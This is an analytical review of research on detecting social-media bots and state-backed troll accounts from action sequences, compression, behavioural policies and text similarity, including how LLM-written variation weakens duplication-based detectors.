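Cresci and colleagues tested Social Fingerprinting on 991 bots that had retweeted a Rome mayoral candidate, 464 bots that had advertised Amazon products, and 3,474 verified humans. To find the humans, the team sent random Twitter users a simple question and kept everyone who answered. To find the bots, two judges examined everyone who had retweeted the candidate or posted the suspicious Amazon links, though they agreed much less often about the Amazon accounts. About half of the candidate's retweeters were bots, as were 89% of the accounts that posted the links.

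The bots had long histories for the method to analyse. The Rome accounts averaged about 1,600 tweets each, and the Amazon accounts about 3,060, close to the maximum that Twitter would supply. The human accounts averaged about 2,400.

The team made a test set from each group of bots by adding a similar number of human accounts. In the Rome set, the steepest drop came after about 980 accounts, which shared a run of about 400 letters. In the Amazon set, it came after about 400 accounts, which shared a run of about 1,750 letters. The team also ran three other methods on the same accounts. In the table, "missed" means bots that a method classed as genuine, and "false" means humans that it flagged as bots.

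| Method | Rome: missed | Rome: false | Rome: MCC | Amazon: missed | Amazon: false | Amazon: MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting, supervised | 26 | 18 | 0.955 | 18 | 10 | 0.940 |
| Fingerprinting, unsupervised | 28 | 18 | 0.952 | 66 | 0 | 0.867 |
| Grouping by links, hashtags, mentions and retweets | 56 | 54 | 0.886 | 30 | 41 | 0.847 |
| Clustering on 126 features, mostly text | 636 | 285 | 0.059 | 322 | 162 | −0.043 |
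| Single-account classifier for evasive spammers | 822 | 131 | 0.043 | 274 | 71 | 0.287 |

Labels made almost no difference on the Rome set, where the drop was already in the right place. On the Amazon set, the automatic cut came too early. It flagged no humans but missed 66 bots. The supervised cut caught 48 of those bots but also flagged ten humans.

The paper's text reports fewer errors on the Amazon set than its table does. In the text, the unsupervised version missed 33 bots, while the supervised version missed 4 and raised 8 false alarms, for an MCC of 0.949. Those counts produce the stated scores if they cover half of the accounts, presumably the half the team held back for testing. The table's counts cover the whole set, including the accounts the team used to choose the supervised threshold. Including those accounts should inflate the supervised version's score, but its MCC is slightly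 higher on the held-back half than on the full set, so the effect must be small.

The grouping method, which came closest to fingerprinting, is a useful comparison because it ignores order and uses only seven features. On the Amazon set, it was nearly as good as unsupervised fingerprinting by MCC and had the same F1, 0.923. It found more of the bots but also flagged 41 humans, while fingerprinting flagged none. Fingerprinting had a clear lead only on the Rome set, where it made fewer than half as many errors. Cresci and colleagues argue that the grouping method's features happen to suit these two campaigns and might not work against bots that do something else, such as selling followers. That is plausible, but they did not test either method on such bots. Fingerprinting would also need a new alphabet to record follows, which a tweet-type string leaves out.

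The benchmark by Cresci and colleagues also includes BotOrNot, which has an MCC of 0.174 on the Rome set and 0.738 on the Amazon set. The Amazon result needs some caution because the stated accuracy, 0.922, is lower than both the share of bots BotOrNot recognised (0.950) and the share of humans (0.981). Accuracy is a weighted average of those two shares, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

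All the fingerprinting scores so far use the tweet-type alphabet. The two content alphabets did somewhat worse on the Rome set, where unsupervised fingerprinting had an MCC of 0.915 with three content letters and 0.913 with six. It missed only a few more bots than with the tweet-type alphabet, but false alarms rose from 18 to 48 with three letters and 51 with six. The 2017 paper gives no content scores for the Amazon set, where the six-letter alphabet had failed to separate bots from humans in 2016, so these scores come from the more favourable of the two sets.

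Cresci and colleagues defend the high share of bots in their test sets on the grounds that an analyst would use the method on accounts around one event, such as everyone who retweeted a candidate, and half of those may well be bots. In their test with 1% to 10% bots among 5,000 accounts, they averaged 20 runs at each level and considered the method still reliable at the low end.

It is unclear how far this test can be trusted. Even with 500 bots, a set of 5,000 needs 4,500 human strings, and the team had verified only 3,474 humans. Unless it had other strings, it must have reused some. Two copies of a string match along their whole length, which would make the humans look more like bots. The result may therefore understate the method's performance, but even if it doesn't, it isn't a reliable measure of how the detector would perform on a random sample of Twitter.

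### Shuffled strings

An operator who knew about the method might try to defeat it by changing the order of the bots' actions. Cresci and colleagues simulated this by randomly shuffling the letters in each Rome and Amazon bot's string 1,000 times. Shuffling keeps each account's number of tweets, replies and retweets the same but removes any pattern in their order.

Shuffling shortened the shared runs, so the original order did contain evidence of common control. But the shuffled bots' curves kept their general shape and remained clearly different from the human curve. The team attributes this to one letter dominating the bots' strings, while the humans used the three letters almost equally. The chance formula predicts the same effect. Strings with one dominant letter share long runs in any order, and those runs barely shorten as the group grows, whereas chance matches between evenly mixed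 strings start short and soon become shorter.

The fingerprint therefore partly detects the mix of actions, which an analyst could measure by counting letters without comparing sequences. It is uncertain how much of what it detects is this mix. The team judged from the curves that detection would still be "rather accurate", but it did not give an MCC for the shuffled strings or compare the method with a detector that only counts letters. The rival method that ignores order performed well, which suggests that the mix accounts for a lot of what the fingerprint detects.

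The shuffling test also depends on who the humans were. The team kept only people who answered a question from a stranger, and such people probably reply more than most. Because replies are one of the three letters, this may have made the human strings more evenly mixed than those of ordinary users. It would not have affected the bots' strings, since the Rome bots never answered people who wrote to them. A sample of users who mainly retweet would have a higher curve and be harder to separate from shuffled bots. Shuffling also leaves each bot's mix of actions unchanged. The team warned that the measure might completely miss future bots with more random sequences.

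A dominant letter can produce long matches outside a labelled test set, as it did in a study of the Brexit referendum. Tardelli, Cresci and Tesconi collected 1.8 million tweets about Brexit from 340,640 accounts over 13 days in May 2016, then downloaded the timelines of the users who had posted more than 100 of them. Most of these users retweeted more than they tweeted or replied, unlike the humans in the 2017 tests, who mixed the three actions evenly. On the LCS curve, a small group had far longer matches than the rest, some of them close to the maximum of 3,200 letters. The team isolated 115 accounts with matches above 2,400 letters, whose timelines were almost entirely plain tweets. An account that never replies or retweets has the string AAAA…, which matches any other such string along the whole length of the shorter one.

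Among these 115 accounts, Tardelli and colleagues identified two sets of coordinated bots. The accounts in one set had women's names and similar usernames, posted the same tweets at the same moments, and all stopped after 27 June. Those in the other had men's names, also posted in unison, and stopped on 10 June. But the group also included automated news feeds that did not seem to be coordinated with one another and probably just tweeted links to new articles as websites published them. The news feeds' strings matched as closely as those of the coordinated bots, and the team could tell the two kinds of account apart only by checking the tweets, posting times and profiles.

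## Judging a single account from its sequence

Social Fingerprinting compares accounts with each other, so it has nothing to compare when an analyst has only one suspicious account, and little when a campaign's few accounts are mixed in with thousands of unrelated ones. Several later methods score each account from its own string. They still depend on other accounts, because they learn from labelled accounts in their training data.

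### Compression

A regular string contains less information than an irregular one of the same length, and compressing both gives a rough measure of the difference. Pasricha and Hayes (2019), in *Detecting bot behaviour in social media using digital DNA compression*, applied this to the three-letter alphabet of tweets, replies and retweets. They compressed each account's string with the software library zlib and divided the original size by the compressed size, so a high ratio means regular behaviour.

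zlib works in two steps. It first looks for runs of three or more letters that have occurred before, and replaces each with an instruction to copy the earlier run. It then gives the most frequent items the shortest codes. A simplified version of the first step, applied to two invented accounts with 24 actions each, gives:

| | String | After the first step | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | ATTTATTTATTTATTTATTTATTT | A T T T (copy 20 letters from 4 back) | 5 |
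| Irregular | TTCATCCCAATTTCACTAACCTTA | T T C A T C C C A A T (copy 4 letters from 11 back) C T A A C C T T A | 21 |

A copy instruction can overlap the letters it is producing, so a single one can repeat ATTT five times. If the scripted account repeated its cycle another hundred times, its compressed string would hardly grow.

The second step saves space even when nothing repeats, provided that some letters are more common than others. The limit on this saving is the entropy of the letter mix,

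H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per letter,

where pᵢ is the frequency of letter i. Three equally common letters have an entropy of 1.58 bits. A 90/5/5 mix has 0.57, so a string of that kind shrinks a great deal even if its order is random. Compression therefore has the same weakness as the longest common substring: it responds to the mix of actions as well as to their order, and a person who mostly retweets will look regular.

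Pasricha and Hayes found a mean compression ratio of 10.53 for bots and 4.43 for genuine users. The bots' ratios varied far more, with a standard deviation of 15.28 against 2.00. Both the original and compressed sizes behind these ratios include 33 bytes that Python adds to every object of this type. Without those bytes, the average genuine user's 2,622 letters shrank to about 580 bytes, or 1.77 bits per letter. A random sequence of three equally common letters would need at least 1.58 bits per letter, so almost all of zlib's saving on genuine users came from there being only three letters. The average bot's string needed 0.44 bits per letter.

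The average of 10.53 probably includes more bots than the paper describes. The stated mean length is 704 letters, but the Rome and Amazon bots averaged about 2,070 tweets each. Adding the 3,457 bots that promoted a phone app, with about 124 tweets each, brings the mean down to almost exactly 700. Short strings have low ratios because the fixed 33 bytes are a larger share of the total, so 10.53 is probably too low for the Rome and Amazon bots.

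The two researchers classified accounts with logistic regression, which here draws a straight line through a plot of string length against compression ratio. They trained it on a random half of each test set, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The MCC was 0.968 on the Rome set and 0.954 on the Amazon set, slightly above supervised fingerprinting on both.

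BotOrNot, which also scores accounts separately, did much worse on the same accounts. A single account's string can therefore be enough to recognise a bot that looks ordinary in other respects. But the classifier was trained on half of the same botnet, so the test does not show how well it would detect bots running a script it was not trained on. String length may also have contributed to the result, because the Rome bots had posted less than the humans and the Amazon bots more. The results include no classifier based on length alone.

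*A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media* (Loru, Di Marco and colleagues, 2026) later applied compression to group detection again. It compresses the strings of two accounts together and links the pairs that share the most.

### Counting two-letter words

Nwala and colleagues designed BLOC, the encoding with symbols for pauses, to count short patterns instead of matching long ones. They cut each string into words, which in the simplest version are all the pairs of neighbouring symbols. The bridge-toll account's action string, Tr.p.Tr.PT.Tr.p, has 15 symbols and therefore 14 overlapping words. If the first retweet goes out more than a minute late, the string becomes T.r.p.Tr.PT.Tr.p, which has 15 words.

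| Word | Tr | r. | .p | .T | p. | .P | PT | T. | .r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original timing | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First retweet delayed | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each row of counts is a vector, which places the account at a point in a space with one dimension per word. A common way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

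cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|) = 28 / √(30 × 29) = 0.95.

A value of 1 means that the two accounts use the words in the same proportions. The delay removed one word and added two, which barely changes the value here and would change it less in a string of several hundred symbols. The longest common substring is far more sensitive to an extra symbol. But the vector discards nearly all of the order, so it can show that a retweet often follows a tweet, but not whether the account repeats the same forty-step routine every day.

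Some words, such as a lone t for a post that contains only text, occur in almost every account and reveal little. Nwala and colleagues therefore multiply each count by a factor that is larger for rare words:

wᵢ(a) = fᵢ(a) × (1 + log(D / dᵢ)),

where fᵢ(a) is the number of times word i occurs in account a, D is the number of accounts, and dᵢ is the number of accounts that use the word. With natural logarithms and 1,000 accounts, a word that everybody uses keeps its plain count, while a word that only ten accounts use counts 5.6 times as much.

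The software can also cut the string at the pauses, so that each word is one uninterrupted burst of activity. In the team's three example accounts, words averaged 1.35 symbols for a human, 3.88 for a cyborg the team built to post news threads, and 4.0 for a bot that mainly retweeted in bursts. The software can shorten both rrrr and rrrrr to rrr+ so that they don't count as unrelated words.

A standard classifier can then learn which words distinguish bots from people. In a table of earlier results, Schneider and colleagues list an F1 of 0.892 for BLOC on 14 labelled collections of Twitter accounts. Such a classifier estimates the probability that an account is a bot, but not how reliable that estimate is. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a Bayesian neural network, which uses a range of plausible values for each of its weights instead of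 a single value. The network also estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from the account being ambiguous and how much from the limits of the model. An analyst could act on the results with low uncertainty and collect more posts from the remaining accounts.

### Change over time

An account can also look suspicious because its habits change. @TEN_GOP, a Russian troll account on Twitter, switched abruptly between varied and repetitive activity. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that uses only the size of such changes.

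They cut an account's BLOC string into segments, either after every long pause, at the end of each week, or after every fixed number of actions. They compare each segment with the one before it ("adjacent") or with everything before it ("cumulative"). The difference between two segments is either one minus their cosine similarity or the normalized compression distance,

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)},

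where C(x) is the compressed size of x in bytes and xy is the two segments joined together. Suppose that two long segments each compress to 100 bytes. If the second repeats the first, the joined string might compress to 105 bytes, which gives a distance of 0.05. If they have nothing in common, it might take 195 bytes, which gives 0.95.

The formula works less well on very short segments. zlib turns four letters into 12 bytes, half of which are a fixed header and checksum. It turns eight letters without a repeated run into 16 bytes. The distance between two completely different four-letter segments is therefore only (16 − 12) / 12 = 0.33.

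An account's record of change is its full set of distances. The team sorts the distances between action segments into ten ranges and does the same for content segments, which describe links, hashtags and other features of the posts. The share of distances in each range gives 20 numbers per account. To classify a new account, a nearest-neighbour classifier finds the labelled accounts with the most similar numbers and takes a vote among their labels.

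Human accounts were fairly consistent. In several collections, most distances fell between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots varied more. Some bot collections had very small changes, as a fixed script would produce, and others had very large ones, perhaps because the operators had repurposed old accounts.

The team tested bot detection on 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans from 14 collections, using at most the 300 latest tweets from each account. The best version cut the string into sets of four actions and used compression to measure how much each set differed from everything before it. Its F1 was 0.86, compared with 0.92 for Botometer-v4, a later version of BotOrNot, on the same data. The 0.06 gap is small for a method that uses 20 numbers and ignores profiles, wording and social connections.

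Ariyarathne and colleagues suggest that compression did well because it accounts for the order of actions, which cosine similarity ignores. Their results only partly support this. Compression raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.86 when each set of four was compared with the whole history, but made no difference when each set was compared only with the previous one, perhaps because of the fixed bytes in short compressed strings.

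The same 20 numbers can identify accounts in an influence campaign. The team tested this on accounts from 32 campaigns that Twitter had exposed and an equal number of control accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They compared the classifier with three methods that detect coordination by finding accounts that retweet the same posts, use the same hashtags, or are active at the same moments. The table gives the F1 for the four campaigns with the most accounts and for three others, along with the mean for all 32.

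| Campaign | Behaviour change | Same retweets | Same hashtags | Same times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China 4 (large) | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Venezuela 4 (large) | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Spain (large) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Uganda 2 (large) | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Qatar | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Russia 4 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Venezuela 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
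| Mean of 32 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Behaviour change had the best score in 24 of the 32 campaigns and never fell below 0.71. But matching retweets beat it in all four of the largest campaigns. The mean doesn't show this because it gives every campaign equal weight. Comparing accounts seems to work very well when a campaign is large and its accounts share material, and to fail completely on some other campaigns. On fox8, a botnet that posted text from ChatGPT, two of the three coordination methods also beat behaviour change.

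The comparison on the smaller campaigns is less impressive than it looks. Half of the accounts in each test belonged to the campaign, so a detector that flagged every account would have an F1 of 0.67. The hashtag method scored exactly 0.67 in nine campaigns and zero in five, which suggests that it often wasn't separating the accounts.

The behaviour-change classifier also had a large advantage. The team tested one account at a time and let the classifier use the labels of all the others, so it could look for accounts that changed in the same way as known members of the same campaign. The team found that accounts changed in similar ways within a campaign but in different ways between campaigns. The 0.88 therefore measures how well the method finds more members of an already exposed campaign. The score could be much lower for a new campaign. The team also reported the best result from ten classifier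 settings, which somewhat inflates the score.

### From actions to policies

The methods above describe what an account did but leave out most of what was happening to it at the time. Two accounts may both post a new tweet, one because people have just shared its last tweet and the other because its operator has a quota to meet. A behavioural policy, written π(a | s), separates these cases by giving the probability that the account takes action a in situation, or "state", s.

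The simplest way to estimate a policy is to count:

π̂(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the account was in state s and N(s, a) is the number of those times when it took action a. Suppose that an account has received 20 hostile replies. It answered three, ignored three, and started a new discussion after the other 14. Its estimated policy after a hostile reply is to answer with probability 0.15, do nothing with probability 0.15, and start a discussion with probability 0.70.

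Counts are unreliable for states that an account has rarely been in. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fills these gaps by assuming that the account acts as if it were collecting rewards. It searches for rewards that would explain the account's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and searches for behaviour that earns them. Many sets of rewards fit the same behaviour, so the usual method also assumes that the account otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The resulting rewards describe the account's habits compactly, but may not match anyone's actual goals.

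Luceri, Giordano and Ferrara (2020), in *Detecting Troll Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to use inverse reinforcement learning to find troll accounts. They studied 342 Twitter accounts that the US Congress had linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, along with 1,981 accounts that had discussed the 2016 US election. People ran the Russian accounts, and the paper's stated aim was to detect accounts that do not rely on automation.

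Actions alone had hardly separated trolls from other accounts. The team first used an existing clustering method to group the accounts by their sequences of tweets, retweets, replies and mentions. Trolls were 15% of all the accounts. They made up 14% to 17% of four of the five clusters and 5% of the fifth, which consisted of accounts that replied a lot.

The team then added the reactions each account received. At each step, an account is in one of three states: somebody has retweeted it, somebody has replied to or mentioned it, or nobody has reacted. It can tweet, retweet, reply or do nothing. This gives 12 combinations of state and action, and IRL estimates a reward for each. In the version that worked best, the reward is a sum of weights, so the reward for tweeting after being retweeted is the weight for having been retweeted plus the weight for tweeting.

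A classifier that used the 12 rewards reached an AUC of 0.891. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen troll gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary user, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. At the chosen threshold, the classifier found 79.5% of the trolls and wrongly flagged 16.8% of the ordinary users. Trolls had higher estimated rewards for posting new tweets whatever reaction they had received, while being retweeted mattered more to ordinary users.

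*Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues, 2022) used the same accounts but replaced IRL with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The network labels each stretch of up to 200 steps as troll-like or not, and an account's "Troll Score" is the share of its stretches labelled troll-like. About 95% of ordinary users scored 0.02 or less, and 80% of trolls scored at least 0.8. For whole accounts, the AUC was about 0.91.

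When the team removed the reactions and left only the actions, the network found almost none of the troll stretches. Its accuracy of 92% is what it would get by labelling every stretch as ordinary. The team's conclusion that reactions are essential is still too strong, because the AUC was about 0.82, so the network ranked most troll stretches above most ordinary ones. With a lower threshold, it would probably have caught many trolls from their actions alone.

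The reactions may also have helped so much because a network could tell trolls from ordinary users just by how often other people reacted to them, without learning anything about how the accounts responded. The numbers of stretches in the two versions of the data imply that about 88% of the steps in the troll sequences were reactions that the troll did not act on, against about 8% for ordinary users. This difference might reflect the trolls' popularity or the way the researchers collected the data. IRL had used the same accounts, so its results may have the same problem.

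The network did worse on a different set of campaigns. Ezzeddine and colleagues tested it on accounts that had discussed the 2020 US election. Twitter had linked 145 of them to state-backed operations, mostly from Iran, Cuba and Uganda, and the other 400 belonged to ordinary users. The network's AUC fell to 0.80, and IRL did about as well, with 0.82.

Two language-based detectors did much better in both tests, with AUCs above 0.99 on the Russian trolls and about 0.97 and 0.98 on the 2020 accounts. The team attributes the result on the Russian trolls to mistakes that Russian speakers make in English. A language model would remove those mistakes, which is the main argument for using a less accurate method that ignores the text of posts.

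### The Reddit study

Schneider and colleagues applied this approach to Reddit, with more detailed states and a stricter comparison. Reddit had named 944 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency. The team could retrieve no activity for 797 of them, and 99 of the rest had at least ten interactions. The team combined these 99 with 11,965 ordinary users active between 2015 and 2018.

The policy has 12 states and six actions. The states record whether the account has just started a thread, commented or received a reply, and whether the activity is its first. The actions are to start a thread, comment on one, wait for a reply, or reply in agreement, in disagreement or neutrally. A table of 72 probabilities represents each account, and a standard classifier takes this table as input.

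The method depends on wording in one place, where a language classifier decides whether each reply agrees or disagrees. Rewriting the posts could change the policy only if it changed a reply's apparent stance.

The team estimated policies by counting, by IRL, and by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). In GAIL, one program is trained to imitate an account while a second program is trained to distinguish the imitation from the original. The trained imitator is then used as the policy. For comparison, the team classified accounts by text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of their posts. In each run, the team matched the 99 trolls with 99 ordinary users who had equally long histories. The table gives the median macro-F1.

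| Method | First 3 actions | First 50 actions | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy by counting | 0.914 | 0.944 | 0.939 |
| Policy by IRL | 0.889 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| Policy by GAIL | 0.889 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| Text embeddings | 0.742 | 0.897 | 0.912 |

With full histories, sequences have a modest lead over text, 0.949 to 0.912, or about seven accounts out of 198. With only three actions, the lead is large, because trolls often started several threads in a row at first, while most new users began by replying to other people.

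This ranking of behaviour above text is the reverse of what Ezzeddine and colleagues found on Twitter. However, the Twitter detectors used text features that researchers had chosen for finding these trolls, while the Reddit study used a general-purpose language program without adapting it to the task. A text detector designed for the Reddit trolls might have closed the gap.

Schneider and colleagues also tested digital DNA and BLOC, in the Reddit versions with three action codes. Their supplement gives results for the first ten actions:

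| Method | Macro-F1, first 10 actions |
|---|---|
| Digital DNA | 0.624 |
| Text embeddings | 0.822 |
| Policy by counting | 0.895 |
| Policy by IRL | 0.896 |
| BLOC, three-symbol words | 0.896 |
| BLOC, two-symbol words | 0.898 |
| BLOC, single symbols | 0.898 |
| Policy by GAIL | 0.902 |

The main text gives a higher figure, at least 0.924 for all policies "by n=10-20". Both figures can be right only if the higher one applies closer to 20 actions than to ten.

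Digital DNA missed 63% of the trolls, but this was not a fair test of Social Fingerprinting. The test used the longest common subsequence, which allows gaps, instead of the longest shared unbroken run. Almost any two ten-letter strings that use only three different letters will share a fairly long subsequence. Social Fingerprinting was also built for histories of hundreds or thousands of actions.

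In the BLOC results, a list of single symbols did as well as pairs and triples of symbols, and came within half a percentage point of the best policy. Such a list records only how often an account took each action and how often it paused for each length of time, not the order in which these happened. On these accounts, the elaborate methods seem to have gained almost nothing from the sequence. The shuffling test on the Rome and Amazon bots suggested the same.

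The trolls' mix of actions was unusual. When the team grouped the 99 trolls by policy, 50 mostly started threads, which made up a median of 84.6% of their actions. Starting threads accounted for 4.9% of ordinary users' actions. Another 31 trolls mostly commented directly on other people's threads. The remaining 18 behaved more like ordinary users, but still started threads 34.4% of the time and replied less.

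The balanced test also makes the method look more practical than it is. With ten actions, the GAIL classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary users. At that rate, it would flag about 1,020 of all 11,965 ordinary users along with 88 of the 99 trolls, or nearly 12 ordinary users for each troll. An analyst could use such a list to decide which accounts to examine first, but not which to suspend.

None of this directly measures performance on accounts run by language models. The Russian accounts were active before such models could write convincing posts, and the accounts from the 2020 election predate ChatGPT. Many of these accounts belonged to people. Some of the Reddit trolls may have used scripts, since a quarter of their actions came within a minute of the previous one, but the classifiers mainly learned how the staff of one organisation worked. The staff evidently started conversations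 and seldom joined them. A language model can easily answer every reply it receives, so a campaign that uses one need not follow that pattern.

Schneider and colleagues tested how well the policies hold up when behaviour changes. When they replaced 10% of each account's actions with random ones, the macro-F1 of the counting method fell only from 0.944 to 0.934, and at 40% it was 0.909. They also simulated hijacked accounts, in which an ordinary user's behaviour is followed by a troll's. When the ordinary behaviour made up the first tenth of the history, policies scored 0.901 and text scored 0.881. When it made up the first half, the scores were about equal, at 0.861 for policies and 0.866 for text.

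Random changes poorly simulate an operator trying to avoid detection, because they do not make an account resemble an ordinary user. Three real accounts on Reddit's list did resemble ordinary users, and the classifiers always missed them. One started threads only 4.1% of the time and spent 77.5% of its actions on replies. The team found no clear propaganda in the three accounts' posts, so Reddit may have listed them by mistake, or their owners may have used them as cover. An operator could produce the same profile by instructing a model to reply often and start few threads, but would have to give up much of the broadcasting that most of the Russian accounts did.

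## What varied generated text does to duplication signals

Methods based on action sequences don't use wording, but many other detectors do, because campaigns tend to repeat the same text. A language model can reword one message a thousand times at almost no cost.

### Signals that depend on repetition

The simplest duplication signal is several accounts posting the same text. GESIS's *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* describes Russian trolls who played very different characters but copy-pasted similar messages during the #OscarsSoWhite debate about the Academy Awards. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* attributes such lapses to the fact that people who run fake grassroots accounts lack an activist's commitment, so many of them spend little time creating distinct personas or varying what their accounts do. The study concludes that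 such patterns are hard to camouflage, partly because campaigns rarely have the resources to make their staff work harder. That conclusion depends on variation taking human effort, and a language model removes most of that effort.

Exact matching fails after trivial changes, so analysts first clean the text. In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language accounts whose posts X had classified as Japanese. They removed emoji, links, user names and spaces, converted letters to a standard form, and shortened long runs of one character. After this cleaning, the most common wording accounted for 65.6 million posts, of which only 2,327 had matched exactly before.

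Cleaning does not help detect templates, which are fixed sentences with interchangeable parts, such as "I have crossed this bridge for [ten/twelve/twenty] years and never seen such greed." To find these, an analyst measures how many words or short phrases two posts share and treats pairs with a high overlap as near-duplicates.

Analysts can also connect accounts that post many of the same hashtags and links. A shared link to an obscure website is stronger evidence than one to a newspaper's front page, which thousands of unconnected people may post on the same day.

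### One message and two rewordings

A common measure of word overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of different words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose one account in the invented bridge-toll campaign posts this:

"The council is raising the bridge toll again, and nobody asked the people who pay it."

The message contains 14 different words and 14 different three-word phrases. The table compares it with a light rewording, a full rewording and an unrelated post.

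| Second post | Word overlap | Three-word phrase overlap |
|---|---|---|
| "The council is putting up the bridge toll again, and nobody asked the drivers who pay it." | 12/17 = 0.71 | 8/21 = 0.38 |
| "Crossing the river is about to cost more, and once again drivers had no say." | 4/25 = 0.16 | 0/27 = 0 |
| "The bus is late again, and it is raining." | 5/17 = 0.29 | 0/21 = 0 |

The first two posts make the same complaint as the original. A near-duplicate detector with a word-overlap threshold of 0.5 would catch the light rewording but miss the full one. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the full rewording would also flag the post about the bus, which overlaps more with the original. The full rewording and the bus post share only common words with the original, such as "the" and "and". Ignoring common words would therefore reduce both scores to zero, and the detector still could not tell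 the two posts apart.

Word overlap can also stay high when the meaning is reversed. Adding "not" before "raising" in the original reverses its claim, but the two versions still have an overlap of 14/15, or 0.93.

### What still repeats

Reworded posts still have to serve the campaign's purpose. If the client wants people to believe that the council ignored drivers, many posts have to make that claim in some form. If the client wants visitors for a website, the posts have to link to it. The operator can spread the links over several addresses or use link shorteners, but an analyst can follow the shortened links to their destination. Hashtags are easier to drop, unless the client wants a particular one to trend.

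A model that only writes text also leaves an account's reposts and the people it mentions unchanged. Those mentions can reveal a coordinated account. Ichikawa and colleagues found that, among accounts with at least 1,000 posts mentioning someone, the median coordinated account had mentioned only nine different recipients in 2,465 posts. For other Chinese-language accounts, the median was 428 recipients in 1,550 posts.

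Models can introduce repetition when parts of their instructions leak into the text. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, discarded about 0.2% of their generated messages because they contained traces of the prompt. At that rate, an account with 500 unfiltered posts would have a 63% chance of at least one leak. But an operator can filter out such posts as easily as the researchers did. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines an AI-driven influence campaign for both leaked instructions and redundant text.

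### Comparing meaning

One way to match reworded claims is to compare text embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Reddit study used to represent the meaning of posts. A program converts each post into a list and takes the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, as Nwala and colleagues did with counts of BLOC words. Posts about the cost of crossing a river and posts about a bridge toll should score as similar even if they share no important words.

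It is harder to decide how similar two posts must be before they are suspicious. Language models seem to repeat ideas. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave models open-ended requests and found that a single model repeatedly produced similar answers, even when set to choose its words as randomly as possible. Different models also gave similar answers, sometimes with long passages in common.

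*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Pairs of answers to different requests had a median cosine similarity of about 0.11. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used to identify convergence. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remained after accounting for the shared request.

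A model's answers to unrelated requests therefore have dissimilar embeddings. Similar embeddings can suggest that two accounts are working from similar instructions, but they are poor evidence that the accounts use the same model. An operator who gives each persona its own subject and instructions removes much of the similarity, although posts that push the same claim may still have similar embeddings.

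Language models given the same request can produce very repetitive ideas even if their sentences vary. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. But the rest contained many other comparisons, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The team also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, and an operator could do the same.

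Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the Hivemind study had no human answers for comparison. A separate study by Wenger and Kenett included them and, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more similar to one another than people's answers were. This makes it plausible that a campaign's posts would cluster more tightly than genuine users' posts, but creativity tests are very different from political arguments on social media.

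To set a threshold, an analyst would need posts by genuine users on the same topic. Even a small error rate creates many false links, because there are so many pairs of accounts. A discussion among 1,000 unconnected people contains 499,500 pairs, and if 1% of them exceeded the threshold by chance, the analyst would have about 5,000 false links. Requiring two accounts to match on many separate posts would reduce this number but miss accounts that post only a few times.

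### Scoring posts for generated text

The other approach is to check whether a language model wrote each post. Some detectors do this without training examples, by measuring how predictable the words are to a language model. Binoculars, one of the best known, compares how predictable a passage is to two related models. Each token (a word or part of a word) provides only a little evidence, so these detectors need fairly long texts.

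Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, measured this effect on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews, with generated versions from two small open models. The middle column below shows how much generated text Binoculars caught with a separate threshold for each length, set to target false alarms on 5% of human texts. The last column shows the false alarms from using the 200-token threshold at every length.

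| Tokens | Generated text caught | False alarms with the 200-token threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 13.0% | 24.0% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

A 280-character post in English has roughly 60 tokens, so Binoculars would catch about a quarter of generated posts of that length.

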